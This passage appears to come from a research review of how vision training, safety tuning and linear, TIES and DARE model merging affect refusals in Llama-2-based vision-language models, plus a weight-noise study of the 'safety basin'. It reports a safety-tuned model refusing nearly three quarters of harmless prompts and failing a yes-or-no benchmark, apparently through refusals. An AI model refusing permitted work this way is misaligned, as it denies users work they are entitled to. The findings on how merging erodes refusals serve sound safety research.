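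Vision training removed most of the refusals, even though the researchers had screened the training data for safety. Adding safety examples to the same training run helped with harmful requests that included images, but hardly at all with text-only ones. Refusing each kind of request is therefore at least partly a separate trait, and a merged model needs a test for each.

Safety training after vision training worked for both kinds of request, but the model then refused nearly three quarters of the harmless prompts. Its measured performance on image tasks also fell by a third. Almost all of that drop came from one of the three tests, MME, where accuracy fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. On the other two tests, the model lost only 3 to 5 points. MME consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score far above 2%. The safety-tuned model had probably stopped answering in the required form, perhaps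 because it refused.

The researchers then merged this model with a second parent, which they had made by training the vision model further on conversations about pictures. They blended the two linearly:

$$\theta_{\text{child}} = 0.4\,\theta_{\text{safe}} + 0.6\,\theta_{\text{conversation}}$$

Both parents descend from the vision model that gave harmful answers to 96.2% of the requests with images, so the child's refusals of those requests must come from the safe parent's task vector, which the merge multiplies by 0.4. The child still gave about as few harmful answers as the safe parent, or fewer, on both text and images, and it kept most of the other parent's accuracy on image tasks. As in several of the language-model merges, less than half of a strong safety change was enough to preserve refusals.

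The result looks somewhat better than it would on new prompts, because the researchers chose 0.4 using the child's scores on the same tests. Their selection score averages safety and accuracy on image tasks but leaves out refusals of harmless requests. One parent refused 73.2% of such requests, so a child could score well and still be badly overcautious.

TIES and DARE gave slightly lower combined scores than the linear blend. The choice of partner also affected safety. When the researchers merged the safe parent with Tulu-2-VL, a vision model built on a different fine-tune of Llama-2, the child kept its image skills but became less safe. Tulu-2-VL itself gave harmful answers to 95.4% of the requests with images, about the same as the vision model behind the first pair. The difference may be because the first two parents share both a vision model and a chat model, while Tulu-2-VL is less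 closely related to the safe parent, so merging them also mixes two different sets of chat training. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

Finally, they merged the first child with Tulu-2-VL. This grandchild was less safe than the first child but better at image tasks, and it had the highest combined score of all. An evolutionary search using that score as its fitness function would have kept the grandchild and discarded the safer first child.

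These results come from one family of 7-billion-weight models, and Llama-2-7B-Chat is unusually cautious to begin with. They don't show how current vision-language models respond to merging.

The evidence on the safety basin covers newer models but not merged ones. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and InternVL2.5-8B. In all three, performance stayed nearly constant up to a certain noise level and then collapsed, as it does in language models. The basin was widest for reading text in pictures and narrower for safety, interpreting charts and answering university-level questions about images.

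Noise strong enough to damage refusals could therefore leave a model's ability to read text in pictures intact, so a quick test of basic vision skills would miss the damage. The safety test used only the hate-speech part of a larger benchmark, and refusals of other harmful requests may withstand more or less noise. Merging also moves the weights in a trained direction rather than a random one, and a much smaller change in that direction may be enough to damage refusals.
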